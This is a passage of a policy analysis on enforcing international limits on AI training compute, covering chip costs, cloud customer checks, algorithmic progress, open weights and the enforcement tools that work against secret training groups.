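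SSI relies on other companies for its computing. In 2025 it reportedly used mainly Google's chips. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest a reported $5 billion in SSI and give it access to Nvidia's newest chips, which should increase SSI's computing tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). SSI had released no notable model or paper by then, but it still had to satisfy a supplier. *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Nvidia got a rare look at SSI's secret research before the deal.

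Reflection AI, an American company, had about 60 employees when it raised $2 billion in October 2025, and said it had secured a cluster to train a frontier model. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory funded by a hedge fund, reportedly had fewer than 200. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. The final run took about two months and 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. DeepSeek estimated the cost as $5.6 million at chip rental prices, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

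All three are lawful businesses, and their size and wealth are no reason to suspect them. Hundreds of AI start-ups have raised $100 million or more, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, so having that much money would not make a group stand out.

### What $1 billion buys

An H100 server costs about $190,000, or $250,000 with storage, networking and other equipment, according to SemiAnalysis. At eight chips per server, a very large buyer pays about $31,000 per chip before buildings and power. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that computing equipment accounts for about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and buildings and power for the rest. On that basis, an installed H100 costs about $47,000. A smaller buyer would probably pay more, so $50,000 is a reasonable round figure. At that price, $1 billion would buy 20,000 installed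 chips.

Globaia's data on data centre construction offer a check on these figures. One site with the capacity of 11,470 H100s cost about $660 million and draws 17.3 MW, or $57,000 and 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent. At 1.5 kW each, 20,000 chips would need 30 MW.

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume that these run at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, in which they would perform

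20,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10^7 ≈ 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP.

They would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in about 35 hours, and 10^26 in 146 days.

Renting would cost much less. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and were advertised at a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, 20,000 chips would cost $240 million to $310 million for six months. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 chip-hours and cost around $2 million, so money is hardly an obstacle to breaking the proposed ban.

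Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN notes that this figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A group with $1 billion could therefore match the training compute of most of those models in less than five months.

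The group could not expect to match the models themselves. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, IT之家 reports, so a newcomer would probably get less from the same compute. The 146 days also cover only a successful final run, which developers learn to do through many experiments. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would last nine days. But Anthropic spent only $433 million in all of 2023, when it was already one of the leading developers.

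The strongest Claude models may also have needed more than 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that better methods have since cut that to about a third. The 20,000 chips would need more than 14 months to match the original run, or less than five months with the newer methods. Older models were much cheaper. Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a statement on Willison's blog (2025).

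### Who else would have to cooperate

Investors are often the first outsiders to learn about a project. Nvidia examined SSI's research before investing, and an investor who risked penalties for backing a forbidden training run would have reason to look just as closely. A group building its own data centre might also need loans. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shift towards leases, private credit and companies set up for a single project. The shift brings in more lenders who might ask questions, but makes it harder to see who is responsible for which debts.

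A chip dealer who turns away a doubtful customer can usually sell to another, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). In a glut, refusing a customer would more often mean losing a sale. The smuggling cases also suggest that some dealers will take a profitable order even when they are suspicious of the buyer.

A site drawing 30 MW uses about as much electricity as 27,000 American homes, so the power company would have to know about it. The government may soon know more too. In November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 MW or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency expects about 1,400 responses and is taking comments until 26 January 2027.

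One megawatt is enough for about 670 H100s, and power use alone is not a useful clue below about 10 MW. The owner of a secret data centre would probably not fill in the survey form. But officials could compare the list of declared data centres with power companies' records and look into large customers missing from the list. They would need legal permission to use the survey this way, because its purpose is to measure electricity use.

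Recruiting the best researchers would be conspicuous. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that even a government would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed. A private group would have the same problem, though SSI's size suggests that it might need only a few dozen people. It could use less exceptional staff if it only wanted to reproduce what others had already done.

Know-how is harder to withhold, because developers have published much of it in papers and free software. They keep their most efficient methods secret, but a group could hire people who know them. The former employer might notice before any government did, and could sue to protect its trade secrets. AI models can also supply some of the missing expertise. If the group used a commercial model, the company running it could detect suspicious requests and close the account.

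### Customer checks by cloud companies

A cloud company can stop a forbidden project more easily than a chip dealer can, because it keeps the hardware and can switch off a customer's access at any time. It can also measure how much compute a customer uses without reading the customer's data. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, which is about 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

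Customer checks would require the cloud company to confirm who owns and pays for each account. If a customer used more than a set amount of computing, the company would ask what it was for, and would refuse or report customers who could not explain. The right amount depends on the limit being enforced. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 million at October's prices, and few customers spend that much. But many lawful businesses could spend $2 million, so a cloud company enforcing the draft treaty's lower limit would have to question all of them.

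American law does not require such checks on all customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The department had not completed the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the reports. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips over the internet.

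The export rules described earlier cover some remote users abroad, but they do not require American cloud companies to question American customers. California's legislature tried to fill that gap in 2024 with a bill requiring operators of large clusters to identify customers buying enough computing to train a very large model, and to be able to cut those customers off, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the developer, not on the company that rents out the chips.

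Barnett suggests that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from cloud companies instead. This would make cloud companies much more important and keep the hardware in a few large data centres that inspectors can track. Small companies would lose some independence and privacy, and would have to trust providers that may also be their competitors. But they would still have access to the chips, so this would harm them less than a ban.

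Any checks would have to extend well beyond the companies that build the most advanced models. These companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Would the warning come in time?

The authorities have to notice a forbidden run and stop it before it finishes. Suppose the group with $1 billion fits out an existing building in 122 days, as xAI did in Memphis. It would pass 10^24 FLOP a day and a half later, or about 123 days after starting work. Japan's police took 124 days to go from the soil sample containing sarin to the eve of their planned raid on Aum. Authorities moving at that pace would arrive too late even if they had suspected the group from its first day.

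A limit of 10^26 would give police more time, because the project would take about 268 days. If they needed 124 days to act, they would have to notice it in the first 144. If intelligence services have an even chance of finding a hidden site within two years, and each of 50 insiders has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one warning in those 144 days is about 28%.

If the police could act within two weeks, the chance would rise to 45%. If a chip registry also had an 80% chance of flagging the purchase of 20,000 chips, it would reach about 89%. These figures use illustrative rates and assume the warnings are independent, but they suggest that governments would gain more from tracing purchases than from responding faster. An early warning from the registry would be close to essential to enforce the 10^24 limit.

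### How quickly the requirement falls

Researchers disagree about how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Another study put the yearly factor at about three, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about four. Barnett cites a range from three to 60.

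A run of 10^26 FLOP now takes about 16,000 H100s for six months. The table shows how many chips a group would later need to reach the same capability in a run of the same length.

| Fall in required compute each year | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 5,300 | 1,800 | 6.3 years |
| Factor of 4 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5 years |
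| Factor of 60 | 270 | 5 | 1.7 years |

If 16 H100s became enough to train a dangerous model, a group could train one without crossing the draft treaty's registration threshold. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable at some point if progress continues, for example if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models to compare. Some developers have used far more compute than they needed, which makes the next developer to reach the same level appear to have made a huge improvement. The lower estimates are therefore a better guide to steady progress, but governments would be unwise to rely on them. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research into better methods, even if training runs do not grow much. The research group METR estimates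 that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, Radar Digital reports. Capability scores have not accelerated as much, and researchers have not agreed on why.

Governments could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to inspect more small businesses and laboratories. They could also restrict research into better methods, as the draft treaty does. Barnett thinks some such restriction would be necessary to hold back AI for more than a few months. He also warns that nobody knows how much compute will produce a dangerous model, so governments might recognise the right threshold only after someone has crossed it.

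### Starting from somebody else's model

A group does not have to train a model from scratch, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a closed model showed a dangerous new ability, governments might have only months to prevent the release of an open-weight model with the same ability.

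Later stages of training can improve a model a great deal. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. The test settings varied, so small differences in score may mean little. Still, a group that downloaded a good model could skip the most expensive stage of training and spend its compute on later stages.

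The draft treaty sets a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models. This limit would apply to such a group, but under the treaty's assumptions 16 H100s would reach it in 73 days. Inspectors would therefore have trouble enforcing it on clusters too small to need registration.

A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In 2023 Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to teach a small open-weight model to follow instructions, for less than $600. Later tests showed such imitations often copied the stronger model's style better than its abilities. Distillation has since become more effective. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models that it had taught to reason by training them on answers from its much larger R1 model, and they did well on mathematics tests.

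The company that runs the stronger model can refuse to supply a group that uses the model's answers to build its own. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use answers to build competing models, and can close the accounts of customers who request unusually large numbers of them. But ordinary customers also make many requests, and neither company can control what people do with answers they have already collected.

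Distillation and open weights make catching up much cheaper, but they do little to help a group get ahead of everyone else. If a treaty froze the most advanced models, a holdout could reach roughly their level by copying, but would have to do its own research to go further. It could spend the money it saved by copying on that research.

### Training on many small sites

Spreading training over many small sites could weaken limits based on cluster size, though it would cost the developer more. A chip registry is the most direct remedy because it records chips when the factory sells them, whatever size of cluster they end up in. Governments could also require owners to register smaller clusters, but they would then have to check many more harmless ones.

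In April 2026 MIRI proposed counting a cluster's memory as well as its speed, so that owners would have to register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its chips were slow. MIRI's simulations suggest that a group secretly training a frontier-scale model across many sites would then need five times as many sites and spend nearly twice as much. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from published experiments to a scale that nobody has tried. The extra sites may matter more than the extra cost, because each one adds potential informants.

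### Which tools work on whom

The table rates each tool against three groups, assuming that the country where each group works wants to stop it. "Strong" means the tool would probably stop the group, "partial" means it would need a tip or some luck to do so, and "weak" means it would probably fail. The ratings are judgements, and several depend on laws that do not exist yet.

| Tool | Group starting from nothing | Group that already owns chips | Group that holds a capable model's weights |
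|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of declared sites | Weak: it has declared none | Strong if the chips are on record | Weak: nobody can prove a deletion |
| Short-notice inspection | Partial: inspectors need an address in time | Partial: chips are hard to move, but inspectors must find them | Weak: copies may be anywhere |
| Satellites and power records | Partial above about 10 MW | Partial above about 10 MW | Weak: a few chips use little power |
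| Informants | Partial: it must approach many outsiders | Partial: it has fewer outsiders to approach | Weak: a few people can run the model |
| Chip controls and registry | Strong: it has to get every chip from someone | Partial: officials must trace old sales | Weak: it needs only a few chips |
| Cloud customer checks | Strong if they cover all customers | Weak: it has no need to rent | Partial: they could stop it renting enough to run many copies |
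| Penalties on backers and suppliers | Strong unless the founder pays for everything | Weak: it has already spent the money | Weak: it needs little money |
| Police raid | Strong once police find the site | Strong once police find the site | Weak: other copies may survive |

A group starting from nothing is the easiest to stop because it has to deal with many people before it can train anything. If it avoids one check, for example by renting chips instead of buying them, it faces another. The main exception is a training run small enough to look like ordinary business, such as one that would break the draft treaty's limit using a $2 million chip rental.

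Groups that already own chips vary more in how easily officials could find and inspect them. A well-known developer would be fairly easy to inspect, because its suppliers, power company and former employees could help officials check its declaration. A group that had quietly bought 1,000 H100s two years earlier would be much harder to find. It would no longer need investors or dealers, so the best evidence would be old sales records, which become harder to collect as chips are resold.

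Almost every tool is weak against a group that already has a dangerous model. Barnett explains that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. He says verifying that a model has been deleted is an unsolved problem, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved versions. He recommends that governments at least monitor the chips of any developer that has trained a dangerous model and watch for attempts to copy the weights elsewhere.

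Hardware would still limit what this group could do. A few chips can run a few copies of a model, but running thousands of copies to work on AI research would take many more chips. A registry and cloud customer checks could keep the group from getting them. That would slow the group down and might give governments time to find it, but they would not have that time if a model could cause a disaster with only a few copies running.

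Some people think limits on AI development can't be enforced at all. They argue that forbidden training looks much like lawful computing, so inspectors would have a harder job than with any earlier dual-use technology. They expect governments to cheat when a better model would give them an advantage. They also expect public support to fade, because a ban would deny people useful products and medical advances to prevent a harm they had never seen. They want governments instead to prepare society for powerful AI and require openness from the leading developers, which are at least easy to find.

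AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes the opposite view, arguing that hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres would be like trying to take off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison works for large companies with known sites, but less well for a small group, because inspectors may not know where it operates.

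A reply to backslashN concludes more narrowly from Anthropic's disclosure that secret projects are easier than planners had assumed, so a pause cannot last as long. The evidence supports this better than it supports the claim that limits are useless. If the required compute fell by a factor of three a year, a thorough registry could make a forbidden run by a new group difficult for several years. If it fell by a factor of 60, the registry might lose most of its value before governments had finished building it.
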